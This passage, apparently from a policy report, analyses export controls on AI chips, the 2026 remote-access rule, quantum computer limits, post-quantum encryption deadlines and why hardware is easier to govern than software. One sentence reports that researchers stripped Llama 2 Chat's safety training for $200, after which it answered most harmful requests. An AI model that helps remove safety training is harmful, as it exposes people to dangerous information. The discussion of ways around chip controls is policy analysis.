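The A100 therefore joined the EU list on 20 November, four years after the United States listed it. The H20's performance density is too low for the new band. The EU limits still leave out some chips that are on the main US list, such as one with a TPP of 5,000 and a performance density of 5.

Exporters need authorisation to send an H100 from the EU to any destination. According to National Law Review, exporters who meet the conditions can generally use a standing authorisation for eligible shipments to countries such as Japan, Britain and the United States, but for China they must apply to their national authority.

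European companies design few chips of this kind, so the entries probably matter most for machines that pass through Europe or leave it second-hand. Under the general notes in the European Commission's 2025 list, the controls cover used goods as well as new ones, and an exporter may not avoid a control by installing a listed chip in an unlisted machine if the chip is the machine's principal element and can feasibly be removed.

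### Lists of named buyers

A technical limit treats all buyers in a country alike. BIS also keeps an end-user list, the Entity List, which often covers goods far below any technical limit. It has added Chinese supercomputing organisations in several rounds:

| Date | Supercomputing centres | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Changsha, Guangzhou, Tianjin | National University of Defense Technology |
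| June 2019 | None | The computer maker Sugon, three related chip companies, and a computing institute in Wuxi |
| April 2021 | Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi, Zhengzhou | Three chip designers, including Phytium |

In 2015 the US government said it was restricting exports to Chinese supercomputing centres because it believed their Tianhe machines were being used for work on nuclear explosives. Later rounds of restrictions also covered companies that could supply the centres with Chinese chips.

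Controls on exports from the United States would not by themselves stop a listed centre from buying chips made in Taiwan. In October 2022 BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to 28 listed Chinese organisations. The rule requires a licence to supply them with goods made abroad using American technology or equipment. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American equipment, so the rule covers most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

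A list of names is easy to check against but also easy to get around, because a listed organisation can buy through a company with another name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its lists to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It soon suspended the change for a year, and the suspension will end on 9 November 2026 unless it is extended (BIS, 2025).

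### Renting chips instead of buying them

Listed-item limits and lists of buyers both concern who receives a chip, but a company that rents time on chips in another country never receives one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its rules on China. Data centres there rented the chips' computing power to Chinese companies, apparently within the law.

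BIS closed most of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

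Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750, a figure from TechCrunch. In servers of eight, 760 H100s draw just under a megawatt, so nobody could find such a rental from a satellite image. The threshold is also small compared with the largest machines. El Capitan has about 44,500 chips that each do 981 teraFLOP/s at FP16, which is about 700 million TPP (44,500 × 981 × 16).

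| Machine | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lux | 160 million | 13 |
| LineShine | 175 million | 15 |
| El Capitan | 700 million | 58 |
| Colossus 2 | 23 billion | About 1,950 |

Training Llama 3.1 405B on 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about four years. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run a popular service or train a modest model without its supplier needing a licence under this rule, but not enough to train a leading model.

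Suppose a Norwegian company buys 5,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese firm. The supplier must ask about the data centre's customers but needs no licence under the new rule. If the Norwegian company later rents the same firm another 500, the company itself must get a licence from BIS, even though the chips stay where they are. Chips the Chinese firm uses through a middleman also count towards the total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that two of the company's sites count together if a network lets them share work as one.

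This is a better test of whether chips work together than the volume limit in the definition of a supercomputer, but it misses chips at sites that are not linked. A Chinese firm could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. It could not easily train one large model on them, but it could use them to answer its users' questions, since that work is easy to divide among separate sites.

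Suppliers can't protect themselves by asking no questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" under US export rules includes awareness of a high probability. If a data centre will not or cannot identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that renting to a non-Chinese customer counts if that customer is training AI models for a Chinese company. The rules exempt systems that only recommend products or content, such as those online shops and social media companies use, but the data centre's supplier must report to BIS to rely on the exemption.

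Data centres that already rent more than 12 million TPP to such companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS also requires a licence to send any AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if BIS receives the monthly reports. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, but most other firms don't, probably because they count it among the countries for which BIS restored an older requirement. The same rule formally repeals a 2025 worldwide licensing framework that BIS never enforced, including the framework's control on model weights.

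The threshold is likely to become outdated quickly. Reaching 12 million TPP takes 300 B200s or 200 B300s, but 86 Rubin chips are enough, because each has a TPP of at least 140,000 (17,500 teraFLOP/s × 8 bits). That is little more than one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If BIS doesn't change the threshold, within a few years it will cover rentals that the industry considers small, much as the MTOPS limit came to cover desktop computers.

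### The dispute over the remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits through data centres in third countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the reasoning that remote use can raise the same concerns as shipping the chips to China. This is clearly right for training an AI model. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia can train the same model as one that owns them in Shanghai, although the American government can later cut off the rental but cannot take back chips already in Shanghai.

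The strongest criticism concerns what BIS says its rules already required. Since October 2023, they have required a licence for chips that are "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this always included chips in other countries if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that read the words more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such claims contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which it would not have needed if it already had the power. These law firms advise companies that the rule affects, but the earlier advice is BIS's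 own, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone should have known the rule covered remote use.

BIS has a stronger legal case for controlling future shipments, because a licence for shipping a chip to a data centre with a known use is an ordinary end-use control. Its authority is doubtful when the Norwegian company changes its customers without moving a chip. BIS can argue that this change needs a licence, since US export rules have long treated a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer that can need one. But the operator isn't American and sells a service, so a court might want clearer authority from Congress.

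Chipmakers also object to the cost. In comments on the 2023 rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) argued that American chip companies make more than 80 percent of their sales abroad and need that income to fund the research that keeps them ahead. The argument is weaker against the remote-access rule than against a ban on sales, because a data centre in Malaysia can still buy American chips with a licence and find non-Chinese customers. AI companies elsewhere are buying nearly every advanced chip that factories can make, so a lost rental to a Chinese firm may cost Nvidia very little for now, though it would cost more if supply caught up with demand.

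The rules still treat renting computing power differently from buying chips. BIS will review applications to rent out computing power above the threshold case by case, whatever the chip, but a company that wants to buy a B200 for use in China faces a presumption of denial. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting a thousand B200s in Norway than of buying one for use in Shenzhen, unless it would use more than half of the data centre and BIS applies its wide reading of the 2023 rule.

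## How the law draws a line around quantum computers

A quantum computer does so little floating-point arithmetic that no limit in TPP or weighted teraFLOPS would apply to it. Governments instead use the number of physical qubits in the machine and the error rate of its two-qubit gates.

The American version, entry 4A906 of the US control list, took effect in September 2024 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). It uses the error rate of the controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1. (This is equivalent to the CZ gate from the earlier example with a Hadamard gate on the second qubit before and after.) An exporter needs a licence for a machine in any of eight bands. The last column of the table, which isn't part of the rule, shows how many errors to expect, on average, when the smallest machine in the band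 uses each qubit in one gate, at the highest error rate that still puts it on the list.

| Physical qubits | On the list if the C-NOT error is at most | Errors per round of gates |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate | No limit |

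The EU's counterpart is entry 4A506 of its 2025 list. According to slides from the Singapore government, it uses the same two measures, number of qubits and C-NOT error. The US entry starts at exactly 34 qubits, though press reports often put the limit at "more than 34 qubits".

### Which qubits count

The rule counts only physical qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working":

- **Fully controlled** means that the operator can calibrate the qubit, set it to a starting state, apply gates to it and read it out.
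- **Connected** means that the machine can carry out a two-qubit gate between any pair of working qubits. They don't all need direct links, so a chain of swaps between neighbours seems to be enough.
- **Working** means that the qubit does universal quantum computation, the kind that can run any quantum algorithm, at the quality in the machine's specification.

Under these definitions, only the 120 qubits that users can program on IBM's Nighthawk r2 seem to count, not all 458. That would put the machine in the band for 100 to 199 qubits, where the error limit is 0.1 percent, rather than the band for 350 to 499, where it is 0.3 percent.

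The C-NOT error is the average for neighbouring pairs of qubits, so a maker can't cite only its best pair to get a machine onto the list for prestige, or only its worst pair to keep it off. The definition leaves out errors that occur while qubits are waiting, being moved or being read.

### Three machines

The Chinese company Origin Quantum built a 72-qubit superconducting machine in 2024, according to MERICS (2024), a German research institute that studies China. The table compares it with Helios and Willow.

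| Machine | Qubits | Highest error on the list at that size | Its own error | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios | 98 | 0.01% | About 0.08% | No |
| Willow | 105 | 0.1% | Roughly 0.3 to 0.5% | No |
| Origin Quantum's machine | 72 | 0.01% | Almost certainly far above 0.01% | No |

The figure for Willow is an estimate, calculated by dividing the surface code's threshold by Willow's suppression factor. An exact figure for Origin Quantum's machine is unnecessary because the machine would need an error rate one-eighth that of Helios.

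With two more qubits and the same gates, the 98-qubit Helios would need a licence, because the error limit rises tenfold at 100 qubits. A maker could stop at 99 qubits to avoid this, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the chip limits. Whether a 100-qubit version needs a licence would also depend on how the maker measures errors. The definition refers to the error of the physical gate, which is about 0.08 percent for Helios. If officials instead used the 0.2 percent that researchers inferred from full circuits, the 100-qubit version would not need one.

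The bands can also rank a less capable machine above a more capable one. Quantinuum's H2-1 has 56 qubits and can run random circuits six times as large as IBM's 156-qubit ibm_boston can. Yet H2-1 would be on the list only with an error rate of 0.01 percent or lower, while ibm_boston would be on it at 0.1 percent or lower. The legal definition treats both machines as equally "connected", although only H2-1 can bring any two qubits together without swaps.

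### Why the count is in physical qubits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that the number of physical qubits measures engineering progress. Going from tens of qubits to thousands requires better chips, wiring, control electronics and readout, and a country that has mastered these can probably scale up further.

A limit on logical qubits would also be hard to apply at a border. Helios has held 94 logical qubits, 48 or one, depending on the code, and the user changes the code by running a different program. Under a limit of 50, for example, whether the machine needed a licence would depend on software that the buyer could change after delivery.

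BIS allows larger machines a higher error rate because they have room for error mitigation and error correction. It says the tolerable error rate levels off at about 1 percent for machines with around 2,000 qubits. That rate is close to the surface code's threshold.

The last column of the threshold table fits this reasoning. A machine with 700 qubits and a 0.5 percent error rate makes nearly two errors each time all its qubits go through a gate, so without error correction it can't run more than a few rounds. With error correction, it has room for seven distance-7 surface-code qubits of 97 physical qubits each. But the top band doesn't fit the reasoning, because it has no error limit. A machine with 2,000 qubits and a 5 percent error rate would be on the list, although the surface code could not make it reliable.

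The exact figures hardly matter for codebreaking, because even the smallest machine in the estimates for breaking RSA-2048 uses about 11,000 atoms as qubits. That is more than five times the number at which every gate-based quantum computer needs a licence.

### Why 34?

For more than a year, governments didn't explain the numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* reports that France, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada had adopted identical limits, and that Britain cited national security in declining to give its reasons. *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), from Germany's research network DFN, found no valid official justification for the limits, which also cover machines too weak for practical use.

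BIS partly explained the limit when it published the American rule. It said that a near-term generation of quantum computers would have 34 or more qubits at the stated error rates, and that this was sophisticated enough to need controls. That explains why the limit is in the tens, but not why it is 34 rather than 30 or 40.

Christopher Monroe, a physicist who co-founded the quantum computer maker IonQ, suggests in *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers* that the line may mark where ordinary computers can no longer simulate a quantum one. This is doubtful unless the officials were thinking of a single server, because the full state of 34 qubits fits in one large server and an exascale machine has simulated 50 qubits.

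The 34-qubit threshold may instead come from error correction. The smallest surface code that can correct an error uses 17 physical qubits, so two of them use exactly 34, the minimum for a gate between two error-corrected qubits. This would fit the importance BIS gives to error correction, but it may be a coincidence, and no government has given it as the reason.

Monroe's main objection applies whatever the origin. He points out that a quantum computer isn't useful just because nobody can simulate it, and he expects severe limits on such machines to stifle research. His former company sells quantum computers, so he has an interest. But the random-circuit experiments support his first point, since they are hard to simulate and solve no practical problem. His second point depends on how many machines the rule stops, and so far the rule doesn't cover some of the best ones.

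### Photons and annealers

Photonic machines fit the definitions badly. BIS notes that they may contain no lasting object that could be called a qubit, because they create photons during the computation and then discard them. The rule still covers them, and it names "one-way" quantum computers, which work mainly by measuring a large entangled state piece by piece.

But the law doesn't make clear how to count photons. Suppose a machine holds 20 photons at a time and measures 10,000 over a run. If only the photons present at one moment count, the machine is below the limit of 34, but if all of them count, it is in the top band and needs a licence whatever its error rate. It is also unclear whether a failed gate counts as an error, since many photonic gates fail by design and the machine tries again. If each failed attempt counts, hardly any photonic machine with fewer than 2,000 qubits would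 be on the list.

The rule excludes annealers, which guide their qubits gradually towards a low-energy state that represents a good solution to an optimization problem. Some have thousands of qubits, but they don't run sequences of gates, so they can't run Shor's algorithm in its usual form. Excluding them makes sense if the concern is codebreaking.

### Parts, software and know-how

The same American rule covers parts and materials, including these:

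| Item | What puts it on the list | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration systems | At least 600 microwatts of cooling power at 0.1 degrees above absolute zero or colder, for more than 48 hours | Keep qubits cold |
| Signal amplifiers | Limits on temperature, frequency and noise | Make weak signals from the qubits readable |
| Control chips | Designed to work at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder | Control qubits from inside the refrigerator |
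| Cryogenic wafer probers | Stated technical limits | Test many qubit chips quickly while cold |
| Purified silicon and germanium | Enough of the isotopes whose nuclei have no spin | Provide a quiet material for one kind of qubit |
| Qubit chips, control devices and measuring devices | "Specially designed" for a quantum computer on the list | Form the core of the machine |

The cooling limit shows how specialised this equipment is. A superconducting quantum computer draws tens of kilowatts, mostly for a refrigerator that removes about a thousandth of a watt of heat at its coldest stage. BIS chose the limit to separate refrigerators for larger quantum computers from the weaker ones that physicists use for basic research, though it admits the distinction isn't clear-cut.

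Control chips matter because today's electronics sit outside the refrigerator and need cables to reach the qubits. With thousands of qubits, the cables take up too much space and carry in too much heat.

Most of these entries concern machines built around very cold chips. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines depend more on lasers and vacuum chambers, which have many other uses. The rule names ion-trap chips, but an ordinary laser isn't "specially designed" for a quantum computer just because it works in one. The controls on parts therefore restrict these two types of machine less, even though trapped-ion machines have the lowest logical error rate so far and neutral-atom machines have the lowest estimate of the number of atoms needed to break RSA-2048.

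The software entry for quantum computers, 4D906, covers programs for developing or producing qubit chips and control devices. It doesn't cover a program that runs Shor's algorithm. A separate entry covers "technology", which in export law means the information needed to develop or make an item. The EU list also has entries for software and know-how, according to AFM, a Spanish industry association.

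### Foreign staff

Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Enforcing this strictly would have hurt American quantum companies, because more than half of the relevant US degrees go to temporary residents. BIS writes that a licence requirement for staff from countries such as China and Russia would be "devastating" to progress in the field.

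It therefore gave these employees a general licence, so their employers don't have to apply for each person. In return, an employer must report every year which of them have access to controlled quantum technology, with the kind of details a licence application would contain. It must also tell BIS within 30 days when one of them leaves. People who already had jobs at the company on 6 September 2024 are exempt from the licence requirement. The reporting duty was still in the federal code in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports*.

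BIS can withdraw an individual's access if a report raises concerns. The reports give the government a list of people to watch with little disruption to research, but the system relies on employers to notice when someone takes information abroad.

### How the rules spread

The identical wording came from talks in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Proposals for quantum controls failed there in 2022 and 2023 because the group decides by consensus. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) writes that Wassenaar still gave its members a forum to discuss these controls, which they later adopted on their own. A French embassy spokesperson also traced the limits to multilateral negotiations, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export*. The headline makes this sound more sinister than it is, since Wassenaar members normally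 negotiate in private.

| Date | Who adopted controls |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Spain |
| February 2024 | France |
| By July 2024 | Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany, among others |
| September 2024 | The United States |
| February 2025 | South Korea |
| September 2025 | The EU, for all its members |

The EU's list entered into force in November 2025, after the European Parliament and member states had two months to object (University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*). It accounts for much of the spread, because it applies in all 27 member states.

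### The licence exception

The American rule gives other countries a reason to copy it. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed quantum computer to any country, including allies, unless the destination qualifies for an exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which requires it to have equivalent controls of its own. BIS decides this item by item, so a country that restricts quantum computers but not refrigerators would get the exception only for the computers.

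This creates four groups of destinations:

| Destination | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Countries with equivalent controls | No individual licence for the items they control |
| Other countries in a group made up mainly of Wassenaar members | Licence needed, with a presumption of approval |
| Most other countries | Licence needed, with case-by-case review |
| China, Russia and other countries of concern | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

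The United States usually lets exporters send many sensitive goods to close allies under a broader exception, but BIS ruled that out for quantum computers. Allies therefore need equivalent controls of their own to benefit from the new exception. South Korea had none when the rule took effect, so its companies and universities could not benefit until at least February 2025.

The exception suits the aim of the rule, because American controls achieve little if a Chinese buyer can order the same refrigerator from Finland or Britain. But it leaves out countries that pose no particular risk and just haven't passed a matching law, so a university there has to wait for a licence that its competitors don't need.

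### Chinese companies and American investors

The technical limits wouldn't have stopped a machine like Origin Quantum's from leaving the United States, so the American government restricted the company by name. In May 2024, BIS added it and large parts of China's quantum sector to the Entity List, which lets BIS require a licence for goods far below the limits in 4A906. According to MERICS, they were listed for supporting China's military.

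The machine also shows why the United States wanted other countries to adopt the same controls. Origin Quantum used German equipment to build it, and the Entity List doesn't apply to goods made in Germany unless they have enough American content or another link to American technology.

The United States also regulates investment in quantum computing. Items on the US control list count as "critical technologies" under the law on foreign investment, so the government can examine even some minority investments by foreigners in American companies that make them. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have forbidden Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or make critical parts for them. The Treasury rules set no minimum number of qubits, so regulators did not have to choose a threshold.

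### Did the controls come too early?

RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2022 that it was too soon to restrict exports of quantum computers. The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which type of machine will succeed, so a government may restrict the wrong parts while cutting its own researchers off from foreign partners and customers. Lawfare expects broad controls to preserve an American lead for about a decade at most, because the technology is young and the experts and hardware makers are spread over many countries.

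The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London, favours acting early. According to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), the IISS analysis identifies a few "choke points", including very cold refrigerators, purified silicon and control electronics. Relatively few suppliers make these, mostly in allied countries. If a government waits until quantum computers are useful, its rivals may already have stocked up on this equipment or learned to make it. IISS also says that export controls alone can't secure a long-term advantage.

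The argument for acting early is stronger for parts than for whole machines. Blocking the sale of a 100-qubit computer denies the buyer very little today because it has little practical use, whereas a refrigerator can be used to build later machines. But the argument depends on rivals being unable to make the parts themselves, and RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the controls sped up China's efforts to do so.

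Governments had to raise their limits for ordinary computers repeatedly as the machines improved, and the quantum limits may also become outdated. Helios is close to the American limit two years after the rule took effect. If machines with a few hundred good qubits become normal commercial products, BIS will face the same choice between raising the limits and licensing ordinary sales.

### Renting a quantum computer

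Companies rent out quantum computers over the internet, and it is unclear how far export law applies to their customers. A user in another country sends a circuit and receives the measured results. The machine doesn't move, and the user doesn't learn how to build one, so the machine arguably isn't exported. This reading matches earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the export rules.

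The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies above 12 million TPP, a measure that has no useful meaning for a quantum computer, so it doesn't settle how the law treats remote use of one. The 4A906 entry has no provision on access over a network. A provider should still be careful with customers on the Entity List, since BIS now takes a wider view of remote use for AI chips and might extend it to quantum computers. Whether a court would accept that extension is even less certain than for chips, because BIS has no rule on remote use of quantum computers to cite.

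For now, the answer matters little, because current machines can't break encryption. Open access also benefits governments, since it lets outsiders test the machines instead of relying on the makers' claims. The answer would matter more if a machine could run Shor's algorithm on RSA-2048. A foreign intelligence service with remote access for an hour or a day each week could then read valuable messages without importing the machine. The operator could refuse to run circuits that look like factoring, but it would have to recognise them, and no export rule currently requires it to check.

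### Replacing the encryption

Governments can also make codebreaking machines less useful by replacing the encryption those machines would break. This works no matter who owns the machine, even if a government built it in secret with its own parts.

The replacement methods run on ordinary computers, and researchers believe a quantum computer can't break them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for these methods in August 2024. One, FIPS 203, is for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key. The other two are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program.

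A FIPS 203 public key is in effect a set of hundreds of linear equations in hundreds of unknowns, with a small random error added to each result. The method also divides every result by 3,329 and keeps only the remainder. Without the errors, anyone could find the unknowns by elimination, the method that the HPL benchmark uses. But elimination multiplies and adds the equations, which enlarges the errors until the remainders look random. The key's owner knows the unknowns, so they can recover the message despite the small errors.

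Shor's algorithm works on RSA because the remainders in RSA repeat at a regular interval. Nobody has found a similar pattern that a quantum computer could use against these equations, but one may exist. A better attack, quantum or classical, could still force NIST to replace the standard.

President Trump set deadlines for the change in Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026 (White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026)):

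| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | NIST | Finish a trial on some of its own systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Federal agencies | Use the new key establishment on their most important systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Federal contractors, once a planned rule takes effect | Comply with NIST's standards, including the new ones |
| 31 December 2031 | Federal agencies | Use the new digital signatures on the same systems |

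The previous target was 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). The order's reason for hurrying is that an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a codebreaking quantum computer exists. The order doesn't predict when that will be, but the reason doesn't depend on the exact date.

This threat probably also explains why keys come before signatures. If someone recorded a key exchange in 2029, a quantum computer built in 2040 could still reveal the messages it protected. To forge a signature, however, an attacker needs the quantum computer while people still trust that signature. An agency would be mostly safe if it replaced its signatures the year before such a machine appeared, but if it waited that long to replace its key exchange, it would already have exposed years of messages.

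Under a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, an organisation has a problem if the years it needs to replace its encryption, plus the years its data must stay secret, exceed the years until there is a quantum computer that can break the old encryption. An agency that started in mid-2026 and finishes at the end of 2030 needs four and a half years. If its files must stay secret for 25 years, the total is 29.5 years, so it is safe only if no such computer exists before about 2056. Few experts would promise that, so starting now is justified even if the threat is distant.

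The order has large gaps. It excludes national security systems, which follow a separate schedule, although the National Security Agency must report on their progress every year. Operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure get help with planning but no deadline. Contractors have no binding duty yet either, because the government has until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule for them, and the proposal alone won't bind them.

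New encryption also doesn't prevent other uses of a quantum computer, such as designing materials for weapons, so it can't fully replace export controls. But against codebreaking it has a clear advantage over the limits in 4A906, which fail if the technology spreads to the wrong buyer. Wider adoption of NIST's algorithms makes American communications with other countries safer, so the White House tells the State Department to encourage those countries to adopt them.

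New encryption standards cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Delaying a quantum computer that could decrypt them is still useful, because many secrets lose their value with time.

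## Why hardware is easier to regulate than software

NIST published its new encryption methods for anyone to copy, and the US government could not take them back now if it wanted to. It can still stop Nvidia from shipping a chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, build a general argument about AI on this difference. The paper has 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, and it warns that not all of them agree with every claim. The argument has four steps:

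1. The most capable AI models need very large amounts of computing power, both to train them and to serve many users.
2. Computing hardware is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies make it. These properties let a government monitor and restrict it.
3. The other things that go into a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) have these properties to a lesser degree, and so does the finished model.
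4. Where a government has good reason to regulate AI through what goes into it, hardware is therefore the best place to start.

The conclusion is only a comparison, so hardware could be the easiest of these things to regulate and still be hard to regulate. Sastry and colleagues rate hardware "high" on all four properties and rate no other input "high" on any of them. They rate finished models "high" only on concentration, because few organisations can make the leading ones.

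### Detectable

Something is detectable if a government can find it without the owner's help. Large groups of AI chips are detectable because they need power, cooling, a big building and usually permits. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100 chips, which need about 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

A single chip is easy to hide, but Sastry and colleagues argue that nobody can train a leading model on a few hidden chips. They compare AI chips with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades, but they admit that uranium gives off radiation that inspectors can measure at a port and chips don't. They also accept that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site.

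This reply has become stronger for the largest sites and weaker for all others. Colossus 2 has nearly 50 times as much power as the Amazon cluster. Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and the Amazon cluster is only 25 megawatts. How easily a site can be detected therefore depends on how many chips are in one place, and a government worried about smaller machines has to rely on sales records or reporting requirements instead.

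### Excludable

AI chips are excludable, meaning their owners can stop other people from using them. To run a program on a chip, a person must have the chip or get access from its owner, who can always disconnect it. A chip can also do only so much work at a time, so capacity one user takes up is not available to another. A published file has neither of these limits, because anyone can copy it.

Export controls test how excludable chips are in practice, and many chips have reached China despite them. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000, or 70 percent of the number in the first Colossus.

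Prosecutions give a lower limit on smuggling, but only if the charges are true. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that defendants had exported or tried to export. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. They did not charge the company. At a rough price of $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, the first case covers about 4,300 chips and the second about 67,000. If most of those servers reached China, the think tank's median estimate is believable.

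Other cases have not reached a court. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that American officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it takes complying with US export law "extremely seriously", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, and nobody has accused Nvidia of wrongdoing in the matter, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

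Smuggling shows that some chips reach buyers who are barred from having them, but chips are still easier to control than files. Someone who smuggles 1,000 chips into China can supply only those 1,000, and the next buyer needs another shipment, while a single leaked file can be copied for everyone. Smuggling also looks small next to legal trade. Observer reports that customers with headquarters in China bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia's products in the three months to late July 2026, about three times the total value in the Super Micro case.

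Remote access was the larger gap in the law. Until the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could apparently rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Rented chips can still be controlled, though, because their owner can refuse a customer at any time.

### Quantifiable

Hardware is quantifiable, meaning that a regulator and an owner can measure it and get the same answer. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network links, so they can write a threshold such as 4,800 TPP and expect exporters to apply it consistently. Skilled people are much harder to measure. Sastry and colleagues point out that citation counts, a common measure of researchers, favour older researchers and vary by field.

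The amount of computing power used to train a model does not necessarily indicate how dangerous it is. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed human experts after training with less than 10^23 operations. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25, at least 200 times as many. A future biological model of AlphaFold's size might help someone design a pathogen, and no threshold meant for general-purpose models would cover it. The 2023 executive order dealt with this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, but that required officials to know in advance which kind of small model to worry about.

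After training, people can also make a model more dangerous with very little computing power. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The model then answered most requests for harmful information.

Sastry and colleagues reply that training computation is a rough first filter for general-purpose models, and that regulators should also test what a model can do. The filter does spare small users. At the cloud prices and chip speeds in the paper, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $520 million:

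10^26 / (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.3) = 3.4 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 94 million chip-hours, at $5.60 each.

(The paper gives a minimum of $100 million, but its calculation uses GPT-4's smaller total.) No student or small company would reach that limit by accident. The limit works well as a measure of who could train a leading model, but it doesn't account for the danger from specialised models or cheap changes to existing ones.

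### Few makers

The companies that make advanced chips depend on a short chain of suppliers:

1. **Lithography.** These machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which it produces by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, after decades of development.
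2. **Foundries.** These factories make chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 percent of the foundry market for the most advanced processes in 2020, and South Korea's Samsung had the rest.
3. **Memory.** AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. The United States put some types on its control list in December 2024, according to Holland & Knight (2024).
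4. **Design.** Sastry and colleagues give Nvidia more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs.

Chips have so few suppliers that a government can have a handful of companies check everyone else. For comparison, each dual-use item on the international nuclear control list reportedly has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The foundry rules apply at a checkpoint that handles most of the world's supply, so a failure there can let many chips through. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a piece of silicon that TSMC had made, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million such pieces. Each is roughly a third as fast as an H100 at FP16, so if they all worked, they would equal over 600,000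 H100s, more than four times the median estimate for a year of smuggling.

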